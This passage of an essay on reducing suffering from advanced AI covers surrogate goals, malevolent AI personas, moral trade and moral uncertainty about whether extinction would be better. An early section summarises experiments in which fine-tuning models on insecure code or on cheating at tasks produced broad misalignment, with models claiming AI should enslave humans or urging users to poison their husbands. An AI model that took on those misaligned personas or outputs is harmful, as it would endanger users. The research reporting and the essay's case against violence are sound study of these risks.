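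A surrogate goal could also provide some protection, and Yudkowsky considered a similar idea in his article on separation. Suppose an AI regards each dollar spent on making some harmless object as slightly worse than a dollar spent on causing misery. If its whole goal were reversed, it would prefer making the objects to causing misery. This wouldn't help if only part of the goal were reversed, or if the AI had a mistaken idea of what makes minds happy. It also assumes that the AI would keep wanting to make the objects, however many it had already made. These designs remain proposals, and it is hard to see how anyone could test them fully without building the kind of system they are meant to make safe.

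### Spite, sadism and other malevolent traits

Some AI systems might want others to suffer even if the suffering didn't help them win a conflict. Spite is a desire to frustrate other agents' preferences, and sadism is a desire for other agents to suffer. An AI that had either trait and controlled enormous resources could be much worse than an indifferent one. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to prevent this by studying "personas", groups of traits that tend to appear together in a language model.

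The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists several experiments on how training can produce bad personas by accident. In the best known, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the models gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, as many as 50% of responses were misaligned. The wider misalignment didn't appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

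Even less harmful training data can have this effect. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained several models, including GPT-4.1, on more than a thousand examples of cheating at small tasks, such as writing poems. GPT-4.1 then produced fantasies about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture led it to give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

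One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted trait during training and drop the request when the model is in use. Because the request already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once that prompt was removed. The method also reduced the misalignment that followed training on narrow tasks, and researchers at Anthropic found that it helped with misalignment caused by cheating.

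However, later work found that prompts similar to the training request can bring the unwanted trait back. Some of the method's apparent benefit also arises because models learn to link their behaviour to the exact wording used in training. A newer version adds a removable component to the model instead of a prompt. It offered better trade-offs across nine set-ups and five model families, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

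These are the strongest experimental results of any work in this section, but they are about misalignment in general, and a model that recommends slavery needn't value suffering for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes more direct, then-unpublished research on whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss.

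Removing spite could also backfire. According to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, this work is only moderately more likely to do good than harm, partly because misaligned competitors may offer worse deals to an aligned AI that seems less spiteful. A willingness to retaliate can deter aggression without any enjoyment of the victim's pain, so removing sadism seems safer than removing spite.

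Keeping malevolent people away from powerful AI requires different measures. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests stronger protection against hackers and better checks on power inside AI companies, and also sees a role for stable democratic institutions. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought sought $3.9 million to continue its work on preventing coups that use AI and to look into areas such as digital rights and space governance. Ordinary governance work and concern about suffering coincide here, because preventing a chief executive from secretly giving a model orders helps protect against both sadists and would-be dictators.

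### Rules for AI that might be sentient

Rules about possibly sentient AI could limit which systems people create or govern how people treat existing ones. Limits on creation are attractive under the strict asymmetry because they prevent bad lives, and the happy lives they also prevent are no loss. On a symmetric view, a long ban could prevent an enormous amount of good, so there would have to be a strong chance that the lives would be bad to justify it.

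The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expect people to create most digital minds unintentionally. If they are right, a ban on deliberately creating sentient AI would miss most of the problem. A more useful rule would require companies to look for signs of suffering in any sufficiently advanced system before making millions of copies. But that would need a credible test for suffering, and there isn't one yet.

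Rules about treatment, such as Anthropic's ban on needless cruelty to its models, can take effect before anyone settles whether the systems are conscious. They could prevent deliberate torment with little sacrifice. But they don't protect a model whose ordinary work is unpleasant, and one company's rules don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

Greater concern for digital minds could also increase suffering. According to the Center's guide, people who see such lives as valuable may create more of them, and some of those lives may be miserable. Such concern could also make a near miss worse. Someone who accepts the asymmetry should therefore choose their message carefully. "Don't make minds that suffer" is safer than "digital lives are precious", although the second may win more support for protecting minds that already exist.

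### What the organisations now work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk has changed direction more than once. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed finding and measuring traits that make AI systems more likely to create suffering during conflict. Taylor and Cook's *2025 Plans*, from early 2025, aimed to build expertise and working relationships with AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers. The Center's later persona agenda moved from measuring dangerous traits to understanding and steering how they arise, and added sadism and other motives for cruelty outside conflict.

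By the middle of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk had two main lines of research, personas and safe Pareto improvements. It had decided to narrow the persona work to malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Very limited staff was holding back the work on safe Pareto improvements. Six of the eight summer research fellows worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements, so the better-staffed line was also the one that other safety researchers were most likely to pursue.

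The Center for Reducing Suffering develops the philosophical case for giving priority to suffering and studies political changes, such as reducing polarisation, that could make compromise easier. This work doesn't depend on which kind of AI is developed. In a society used to compromise, a minority that cares about powerless minds might win protections for them. But the link between polarisation today and the treatment of digital minds involves many steps and is hard to check.

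### Is the work too speculative?

Surrogate goals will prevent suffering only if powerful AIs can make credible commitments, face opponents willing to threaten them, and wouldn't adopt such goals without help. Each condition is plausible, but only a narrow range of scenarios meets all three.

Gloor accepts that predicting s-risks requires forecasts far beyond what anyone has shown they can make. He replies that agents keep pursuing their goals in very different circumstances, so if people can influence the goals of the first powerful AIs, they don't need to foresee every situation those AIs will meet. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* gives this idea some support by arguing that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later, more capable ones. But a mistaken rule could persist in the same way.

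Some of the researchers involved raise a more basic challenge. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk also lists, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé defend setting aside consequences when we have no idea whether they favour one option or another, and conclude that doing so supports near-term work over longtermism. DiGiovanni leads the Center's research on safe Pareto improvements, so even someone working on a long-term safeguard can doubt the usual argument for it.

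The Center also studies how its own projects might backfire, but much of that research isn't public, so outsiders can't judge how well it has addressed that worry. Until they can, the strongest candidates are measures that need few resources and that other people also have reason to want, such as testing models for malevolent traits.

### Would general safety work do as much?

Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, say that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both extinction risk and s-risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have already followed up on the research into accidental misalignment. Their work makes success more likely, but a donor concerned with suffering may therefore add little by funding more of it. Safe Pareto improvements are more neglected, though the evidence that anyone needs to promote them is weaker.

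Gloor argues that work on s-risks isn't just part of alignment, since alignment research can also make near misses more likely. Companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped, so he favours combining alignment work with safeguards against the worst failures. His argument is a good answer to the claim that alignment alone is enough, because a careful developer could reduce the chance of failure and still leave the worst failures possible.

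He also thinks alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in designing these safeguards. The people who first worked on s-risks were drawn to the subject by their moral views rather than by knowledge of how to build AI. The most promising measures now depend on the details of how companies design and train their systems, which alignment researchers understand better. He is appealing mainly to researchers who also think about long-term strategy.

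The first part of this argument is convincing, and the persona experiments fit it, since they required people who knew how to train and test models. But knowing more about AI doesn't by itself give someone a comparative advantage. An alignment researcher may be better than anyone else at preventing s-risks and still do more good, by their own values, through ordinary alignment work. Gloor acknowledges that the choice depends on what else the researcher could do, how tractable they find the problem and how much weight they give to suffering. His argument is strongest as a case for alignment researchers spending a small part of their time on s-risks, for instance by checking that a planned training method couldn't reverse a system's goals.

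## If a view implies that extinction would be better, why should its holders not promote it?

On a non-offsetting view, human extinction could well be a better outcome than survival, but it doesn't follow that anyone may bring it about. Someone can think the world would improve if a miser's fortune went to famine relief and still think it wrong to rob him. People with bleak views of the future generally accept this. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* point out that the best-known researchers and organisations focused on suffering don't endorse causing extinction. One anti-natalist commenter denies that people have any obligation to end humanity, and asks who would take care of suffering animals if we were gone.

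The reasons for restraint count most heavily against violence. They also count against obstructing other people's efforts to prevent extinction, but hardly at all against giving money to a different cause.

### Duties to people who are already alive

The procreation asymmetry is about whether to create people, so it doesn't permit killing people who already exist. Its simplest defence is that someone who is never created has no complaint. That defence also condemns killing, because each of the eight billion people alive today would have a very serious complaint against anyone who killed them.

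Most people accept side constraints, which are limits on how we may treat people even when breaking them would lead to a better result. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. So even if future miserable people would have far more complaints, most people don't think the numbers settle what we may do to one another.

Many philosophers think that constraints give way when enough is at stake, and a great deal is at stake if the future would contain 10^18 bad lives. However, their exceptions usually involve a disaster that is clearly about to happen and an act that would clearly prevent it. Forecasts of the suffering our descendants will cause or relieve are far less certain, and a constraint that gave way to any large enough estimate would protect nobody.

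People also have plans that extend beyond their own lives, for their children, their countries or their life's work. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor divides morality into care, which may be mainly about preventing suffering, and duties to other people, which include respecting their life goals. This second part "would certainly not welcome extinction", at least if the future will be good enough for people to want it to continue. His *Population ethics without axiology* calls it minimal morality and sums it up as "don't be a jerk". On this account, even a painless extinction would wrong people who wanted humanity to continue.

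### Cooperation when each side thinks the other does harm

Most people want humanity to survive, and Gloor has the impression that thinking about population ethics tends to strengthen that preference. He therefore regards work to prevent extinction as part of a fair compromise, even though it may be bad by the standards of people focused on suffering. He says they should not increase extinction risks and should look for more cooperative ways to make the future less bad.

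Tomasik makes the general case for this attitude in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014). He imagines two clubs, devoted to rival text editors, with stalls at the same fair. Each wants new members and thinks the other does harm, so it subtracts half a point from its score for every person the other recruits. If both help to organise the fair, each scores 10. If both work only on their own stalls, each scores 7.5. If only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20.

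This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each club does better by not helping, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither helps than if both do. If the fair is annual, a club that refuses to help this year can expect to be refused next year. Tomasik adds that people feel gratitude, reputations spread, and each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that protects everybody. His rule of thumb is to help people with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice, and to avoid doing them serious harm for a small gain.

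Compromise can also be better than a contest for control. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a race to control the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. If the sides are equally strong, and victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each can expect 50 on average. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species. The welfarists could remove much of the suffering without affecting these, and each side might then get 60 for certain. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, suggests that some compromises could give both sides 80% of what they want.

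These gains depend on the two sides caring most about different things. If both cared only about one quantity, which one side wanted to increase and the other to decrease, they would have nothing to trade.

### A trade between survival and safeguards

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, two colleagues each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. They realise that their gifts will cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. If each thought their own side's campaigners were twice as effective as the other side's, they would regard the two original gifts as equivalent to a $500 gift to their own side. They should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

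A similar deal is possible over the long-term future. Suppose a parliament is considering two bills, and each needs the votes of both a survival group and a suffering group to pass. The survival bill would raise humanity's chance of surviving from 90% to 90.1%. The safeguards bill would pay for measures that reduce future suffering by 1% if we survive. The survival group would rather spend that money on something else, so it won't support the safeguards bill without getting something in return.

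The suffering group takes the bleakest possible view of survival. It expects survival to lead to 100 units of suffering and extinction to none, and it gives happiness no weight. (To keep the example simple, it also ignores the harm that extinction would do to people now alive.)

| Bills that pass | Chance of survival | Expected future suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90 |
| Survival bill only | 90.1% | 90.1 |
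| Safeguards bill only | 90% | 89.1 |
| Both | 90.1% | 89.2 |

If each group opposes the other's bill, both bills fail. If they trade votes, humanity is more likely to survive and expected suffering falls. The suffering group gains even though it thinks the survival bill is harmful, and it would still gain if the safeguards reduced suffering by only 0.12%. The survival group gains as long as it thinks the extra chance of survival is worth the cost of the safeguards.

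Each group would do better still if it got the other's vote and then broke its promise. In a vote swap, as Ord notes, the parties only have to trust each other until both have voted. Longer agreements need more trust. Each side must be able to check that the other is keeping its word, and must believe that the other wouldn't have done the same without the deal. Ord thinks contracts can help with the first problem but not the second.

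Lack of trust and legal doubts may help explain why moral trade is rare outside politics. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge offered to match donations to one main party against donations to the other and send the money to charity instead. It closed before any trades took place, and Ord presumes this was because of unresolved questions about election law. People focused on suffering and people focused on survival have an advantage in building trust, since many work in the same small field and can expect to deal with one another for years.

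### What hostile acts would do to the work against suffering

The Effective Altruism Foundation, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, considered the likely effects of violence committed in the name of reducing suffering. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) think an attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. It could kill a great many people and leave survivors to rebuild a crueller civilisation, with all the dangers the attacker had wanted to prevent.

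It would also wreck the projects most likely to help. Vollmer and colleagues expect that AI alignment researchers would stop working with anyone they associated with such an act, and that donors and talented recruits would stay away. If the public came to despise people who care about s-risks, working to reduce those risks could become impossible.

Vinding also sees risks in milder forms of hostility. He suspects that the worst s-risks would come from conflict, hatred or revenge. If altruists make enemies unnecessarily, those enemies may attack what the altruists care about, which is the welfare of beings whom few others would protect. He doesn't think altruists must therefore give up their principles, and he warns that people can also be too accommodating.

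These arguments are about likely consequences, so they should persuade even someone who rejects every side constraint. They are also fairly robust, because they depend on how people will react to violence, which is much easier to predict than how much suffering there will be in a million years. They don't require forecasts about aliens or distant galaxies.

### The communication guidelines

Vollmer and colleagues worry most about people who combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value by their own judgement, whatever others think, and that they should act literally and inventively on their explicit beliefs. They ask writers to focus on practical ways to reduce s-risks, present the best arguments against their own views, promote compromise and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. They also refuse to tolerate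 violence, even if someone claims it is part of the best plan for reducing suffering.

Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) gives matching advice to people who promote survival and takes the same stand against violence. Both documents put honesty first if it conflicts with their other recommendations.

Knutsson, a former researcher at the foundation's research institute, objects that the guidelines discouraged scholars from defending pessimistic views. The guidelines covered academic work as well as blog posts, and were at first shared only privately. In July 2019 the foundation received a $1 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. Beckstead, who worked for the funder, was one of the two people who investigated the grant. Knutsson asked whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. The funder replied that it had nothing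 to add to its public grant page.

In *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, the foundation said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, citing one grant as an example. It also admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the documents sooner. When a commenter asked about arguing against work on extinction risks, the reply was that this seemed fine. It was more cautious about advocating voluntary extinction, which might inspire riskier material depending on the framing.

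The rule against violence is easy to defend and doesn't restrict philosophical discussion. Asking scholars to say less about whether the future will be bad is much harder to justify, because people can't assess arguments that supporters keep to themselves. A private understanding between a funder and its grantees also invites suspicion, even if nobody did anything improper. Writers can reduce the danger more openly by explaining, whenever they discuss whether extinction would be better, why nobody would be permitted to cause it even if it were.

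### Would the restraint last if circumstances changed?

Many of these reasons depend on circumstances. Suppose somebody refrains from a hostile act only because it would probably fail, ruin her reputation and provoke retaliation. If she became powerful enough to act in secret and was sure of success, those reasons would disappear. Other people can foresee this, so they have grounds to distrust her now.

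Ord acknowledges the problem for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. Most forms of consequentialism imply that it would be wrong to keep a deal when nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation. He also mentions the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a modus vivendi, which people support because it currently suits them, and an overlapping consensus, which they support "for the right reasons". Purely strategic restraint is a modus vivendi. Tomasik accepts that stronger parties get more of what they want from compromises, and a group that grew much stronger would have less reason to keep an old bargain.

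Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay also considers whether it would be all right to cheat in secret. He says no, because deception tends to come out, and he thinks it best to become someone who really wants to help people with other values. That makes restraint more stable, but he admits there may be "a little bit of faith" in it. Oesterheld's section of the essay gives a reason not to cheat that doesn't depend on being caught. If other people reason exactly as you do, your decision to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too. But Oesterheld doubts that most people are similar enough for this to matter much on Earth.

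Side constraints are a better answer because they don't depend on who is stronger or who is watching. Ord observes that a rigid refusal to lie or break promises can make someone a more attractive trading partner. Beckstead and the foundation's authors admit that they can't say exactly why the acts they prohibit are wrong, but people can be more certain of a prohibition than of any explanation for it, as most people are about murder.

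The two-part morality that Gloor describes offers one explanation of why people who hold such a view shouldn't promote extinction. If respect for other people's goals is a separate part of morality, it still applies when cooperation is no longer useful. A person can let concern for those who suffer guide how she spends her time and money, as long as she respects other people's goals. Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* suggests a third reason, which is that virtues can keep people's behaviour steady when their other moral views give no guidance.

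Tomasik's advice to stop being nice to people who exploit you is compatible with this because it applies to favours, such as voting for the other side's bill. If the survival group broke its promise, the suffering group could withhold its votes next time, but the broken promise would not justify harming anyone.

So the charge of instability succeeds against people who think that only consequences matter. A total utilitarian could face the same temptation if she came to expect a miserable future, or if she could replace everyone alive with happier people, so the problem isn't specific to the asymmetry. Those who accept the asymmetry as one part of a wider morality can refuse on principle to promote extinction, and the strategic reasons give them further grounds for refusing.

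### What people who promote survival should do in return

People worried about suffering who accept work that makes survival more likely can reasonably ask for something in return. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik says they should accept other people's ambitions to settle space if the would-be settlers work harder to reduce the suffering that settlement would cause. He would like the settlers to put more effort into making settlement humane and well governed, and less into making it likely.

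Beckstead asks longtermists to acknowledge in their writing that humanity could survive and still have a tragic future, and to mention ways to prevent such a future where the audience is likely to be receptive. Beckstead also asks them to say when a claim depends on assumptions that others reject, such as that it is valuable for many flourishing generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average.

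A commenter on *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* thought this exchange was lopsided. People with symmetric views already have reason to care about terrible futures, so they give up little by mentioning such futures, while people focused on suffering were expected to weaken the case for their own values. The foundation replied that both sides were asked to represent their views honestly and to mention arguments that matter to the other. The commenter partly accepted this, but the two requests do differ, because Beckstead doesn't ask anyone to play down the view that survival is good.

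Money would be a more convincing concession. Gloor recommends compensating to some degree for the expected harm of preventing extinction, through targeted work on s-risks. In the parliamentary example, full compensation requires cutting the suffering that survival would bring by only 0.12%. Real funders can't measure their effects so precisely, but they could set aside a share of each budget for preventing extinction to fund safeguards, and let people who prioritize suffering help choose the projects. This arrangement would be sensible even without a bargain, because measures against one risk can increase another, as noted in the forum's summary of Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*.

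Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, borrows an analogy that compares the future to a lottery with some terrible outcomes. Preventing extinction is like buying more tickets, while reducing s-risks makes the tickets we already have more valuable. He argues that people who disagree about how much to prioritize preventing extinction can still agree on reducing s-risks, as long as nobody tries to do so by causing extinction. He suggests reducing dangers that worry both sides, such as fanaticism, escalating conflict and sadism among the powerful.

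## What should someone do who is unsure whether happy lives count?

Few people who follow the debate about the asymmetry will end up certain. Someone might be 40% confident that extra happy lives add value and 60% confident that they don't. This is moral uncertainty, because even if she knew exactly how the future would go, she wouldn't know how good it would be.

Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, uses an example to show what is wrong with simply following the theory one finds most likely. In the example, Jenny has 51% credence, or confidence, in one theory and 49% in another.

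| Option | First theory (51%) | Second theory (49%) | Average, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 2 |
| B | −100 | 100 | −2 |
| C | 99 | 99 | 99 |

A is the best option on Jenny's favourite theory, but C is almost as good on that theory and avoids a 49% chance of doing something terrible. Choosing the option with the highest weighted average is called maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), partly because it treats moral uncertainty just as standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts.

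### How much confidence in happy lives is enough?

Suppose someone has credence p in total utilitarianism and puts the rest in a non-offsetting view. Suppose also that the two theories agree on how bad each bad life is. If a future's good lives contain H units of happiness, and its bad lives contain S units of suffering, survival is worth H − S on the first theory and −S on the second. (H and S are net lifetime totals here.) The weighted average is

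p(H − S) + (1 − p)(−S) = pH − S.

Survival is therefore better than extinction if p is greater than S/H. This leaves out the interests of people now alive, which are tiny compared with those of everyone who would live in a very long future.

If 99% of future lives have a welfare level of 10 and 1% have a level of −50, the threshold is about 5%. It rises quickly as the future gets worse.

| Share of lives that are bad | H per 100 people | S per 100 people | Credence needed to favour survival |
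|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 50 | 5% |
| 2% | 980 | 100 | 10% |
| 5% | 950 | 250 | 26% |
| 10% | 900 | 500 | 56% |
| One in six | 833 | 833 | 100% |

In the first row, even someone who is 90% sure that happy lives add nothing should favour survival. In the fourth row, even someone who thinks it slightly more likely than not that happy lives count should favour extinction. Nobody can predict the share of bad lives to within a factor of ten, so two people with the same moral doubts could easily reach opposite conclusions.

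The threshold also depends on which asymmetric view she takes seriously. For the earlier population of 100, where 99 people had good lives with some suffering, the threshold is 0.6% on the whole-life reading and 12% on the strict momentary reading, which counts every unit of suffering and no happiness.

Offsetting views have much less influence. On Thomas's theories, if a future's good lives outweigh its bad ones, there is no reason to create or prevent it, apart from the interests of people now alive. Such a theory adds nothing to either side of the sum, so someone with 60% credence in an offsetting view, 30% in a non-offsetting one and 10% in total utilitarianism can ignore the 60%. She should favour survival if 1% of lives are bad, and she is close to break-even if 5% are.

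### Does the theory with the most at stake always win?

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that a theory can determine the result even if someone has very little credence in it. They compare total utilitarianism's theory of value with theories on which the stakes stop growing as the population grows, such as one that counts only average welfare and one that counts only people who already exist.

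In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century. By giving up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare, people now alive could lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives, and the expected gain is 700 million lives. On the total view, this is an expected net gain of 693 million lives, which is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only existing people. A credence of about 1% in the total view is therefore enough to justify the sacrifice. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, a credence of about one in a hundred million is enough.

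A theory can avoid being swamped in this way only if it favors the riskier option more and more strongly as the number of possible future people grows. Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory met this condition, with a partial exception for views on which a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level.

Rozendal points out that asymmetric views can meet it too. If the proportion of bad lives stays the same, a population ten times as large contains ten times as much happiness and suffering. This raises the stakes by making pH − S ten times as large, but it doesn't change whether pH − S is positive or negative.

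Rozendal argues this only for moderate asymmetric views, which give happy lives some weight. He sets strict views aside because he finds it implausible that extinction would always be better. But the formula shows that the same reasoning applies to a strict, non-offsetting view. The large numbers outweigh the interests of people now alive, whichever side those interests support.

People sensibly insure their homes against fires they think have well under a 1% chance of happening, so letting a 5% credence decide whether humanity's survival is good need not be fanatical. Greaves and Ord agree that some credences are too small to matter, such as a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful, but they think an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or a close relative. The same standard applies to total utilitarians who dismiss the asymmetry. If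 one future life in seven were bad, a 17% credence in the non-offsetting view would be enough to make survival worse than extinction.

### Comparing units between theories

The calculations so far assume that both theories measure suffering on the same scale. Rozendal shows how much depends on this assumption, using a moderate view on which a bad life counts ten times as much as an equally good one. This view could give bad lives the same weight as total utilitarianism does and good lives a tenth of the weight, or give good lives the same weight and bad lives ten times the weight. Someone who holds only the moderate view can treat these versions as the same, since the ratio is ten to one in both. But they give different results when she averages the view with another theory.

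Suppose she divides her credence equally between the two theories, and 5% of future lives will be bad.

| What the theories agree about | Average weight of happiness | Average weight of suffering | Value of survival per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad a bad life is | 0.55 | 1 | 272.5 |
| How good a good life is | 1 | 5.5 | −425 |

So a person with the same credences and forecast should welcome survival on one way of matching the units and regret it on the other. Rozendal thinks the first way unfairly favours total utilitarianism, because when credence is split equally between the two theories, the average weight of happiness is always at least a half, however little weight the other theory gives it.

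A strict asymmetry gives good lives no weight, so it can't be matched with total utilitarianism on their value. The reasons for holding it may still help to fix the units. Someone who thinks that only existing people can have complaints has no reason to consider suffering worse than total utilitarians do, so the first method suits her. Someone who believes that suffering matters more than utilitarians realise has a reason to give it extra weight. If the strict view makes each bad life ten times as bad as total utilitarianism does, the threshold for the future with 1% bad lives rises from 5% to 35%.

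The problem is worse for threshold views, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh torture. If such a view agrees with total utilitarianism about the value of happiness, it must treat torture as infinitely bad, and even the slightest credence in the view then determines what one should do. This does not happen if the two views agree about the badness of torture instead.

### When a theory doesn't rank the outcomes

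Greaves and Ord set aside theories that treat some outcomes as incomparable. This excludes the most common form of the asymmetry about value, which holds that a world with extra good lives and a world without them are incomparable. No number can represent the extra lives in the average. Even zero would be wrong, because it would make the two worlds equally good.

One natural solution is to use a range of numbers. Suppose an incomplete theory allows adding a person with welfare of 10 to count as anything from 10 units worse to 10 units better. For someone with 30% credence in total utilitarianism and 70% in this theory, adding that person is worth anything from −4 to 10, so she still can't say whether it would be an improvement. She could call it an improvement only if her credence in total utilitarianism were above 50%.

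The strict asymmetry about value seems to imply that adding a good life can keep any amount of harm from making an outcome worse overall. If so, the range has no lower limit, and any credence in the theory, however small, leaves survival and extinction incomparable. Mogensen warns that radically incomplete theories could prevent expected-value calculations from giving any guidance.

The claim about duty avoids this, at least when there are only two options. Thomas's formulas always give a strength for the reasons on each side, and a strength of zero means only that neither option is required. This is another reason to prefer that version of the asymmetry, though a person can't choose her credences just because they are convenient.

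### Giving every theory an equal say

If theories don't share a unit, someone could rescale them so that each has the same amount at stake. *Moral Uncertainty* proposes equalising their variance, a measure of how widely each theory's values for the options are spread. According to Mogensen, the book favours doing this using only the options available in a particular choice. Population size then doesn't matter, because in a choice between two options no theory can have more at stake than another.

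In a choice between survival and extinction, this method follows the theory with more credence. For someone split between total utilitarianism and a non-offsetting view, the threshold is 50% credence, whether 1% or 10% of future lives are bad. This prevents total utilitarianism from deciding the choice just because the numbers are large, but it also ignores how much could be lost according to each theory, which is what made Jenny's third option attractive.

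Adding an option that both theories reject can also change the result. For simplicity, suppose we equalise the range between the best and worst options instead of the variance, and add a third option, a future in which every life is at −50. Compared with that future, ordinary survival with 1% bad lives is only slightly worse than extinction on the non-offsetting view, so the threshold for preferring survival to extinction falls from 50% to about 6%.

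Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest leaving out any option that is worse than another on at least one theory and no better on the rest. Leaving these options out brings the threshold back to 50%. The alternative is to equalise the theories across every possible future, but Rozendal points out that nobody knows what those futures are or how likely each is.

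### Letting the theories bargain

An older idea is a moral parliament, in which each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. If the delegates decide everything by majority vote and make no deals, a theory with 60% of the seats always wins. If they can trade votes, a smaller group of delegates can get its way on the issues it cares about most, as the suffering group did in the earlier example of two bills.

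Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for negotiations. It starts from a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties can't agree. For each option, the formula takes each theory's gain over that point, raises it to the power of the person's credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. It selects the option with the highest product. This avoids having to compare the theories' units of value, because multiplying all of one theory's values by a thousand changes every product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

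Bargaining gives an odd answer when there are only two options. If the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, someone with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a non-offsetting view should choose a lottery with a 60% chance of survival and a 40% chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would consider that a sensible response to doubts about population ethics. Bargaining is more attractive when a compromise option is available.

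*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) applies bargaining between moral theories to charity. Each theory gets a share of the donor's money in proportion to her credence in it, and imaginary representatives of the theories spend their shares or make deals with each other.

In one of their cases, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. If the representative of each view spends half of Jane's money separately, one half leads to an extra birth and the other prevents one, so the effects cancel out. Both representatives think malaria nets do some good, so they agree to spend all the money on nets.

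The same method can guide a donor who cares about the long-term future. Suppose she has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a non-offsetting view. The invented numbers below show how much good her whole budget would do on each theory.

| Project | Total utilitarianism | Non-offsetting view |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10 | −2 |
| Reduce s-risks | 3 | 10 |
| AI alignment with safeguards against near misses | 8 | 6 |

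If the representatives can't agree, they spend 60% of the budget on preventing extinction and 40% on reducing s-risks. This split is worth 7.2 on total utilitarianism and 2.8 on the non-offsetting view. Careful alignment work is worth more on both views, and when the representatives bargain, they spend the whole budget on it. The other methods sometimes lead to the same choice.

| Method | With these numbers | If total utilitarianism's numbers are 100 times larger | If careful alignment work isn't available |
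|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest theory | Prevent extinction | Prevent extinction | Prevent extinction |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Alignment | Prevent extinction | Reduce s-risks |
| Equalise each theory's range | Alignment | Alignment | Prevent extinction |
| Bargain over shares | Alignment | Alignment | 60% on extinction, 40% on s-risks |

Only bargaining recommends splitting the money between projects here. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would recommend this too if each project's first dollars did much more good than its last, which is often true of small research fields. Michael Plant makes a broader point in the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, which is that maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to lead to a fanatical longtermism, while internal bargaining supports dividing resources among worldviews.

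Bargaining has its own serious weakness, because the result depends on how a person divides up her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to efforts to prevent extinction. The stakes are higher for utilitarianism in the donation and for common-sense morality in the killing. Under bargaining, if she takes the questions separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should let the two die and give the money to efforts to prevent extinction, so that she follows each theory on the decision where its stakes are higher.

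Nobody can consider every decision of a lifetime at once, so this problem is practical as well as theoretical. Nash's formula also treats splitting a budget as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide where all of it goes, which is not what most people who like to split their donations want. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. But bargaining's robustness, shown in the third column of the table, is an advantage for a donor who can't tell how to compare the theories' units.

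### Is reducing s-risks common ground?

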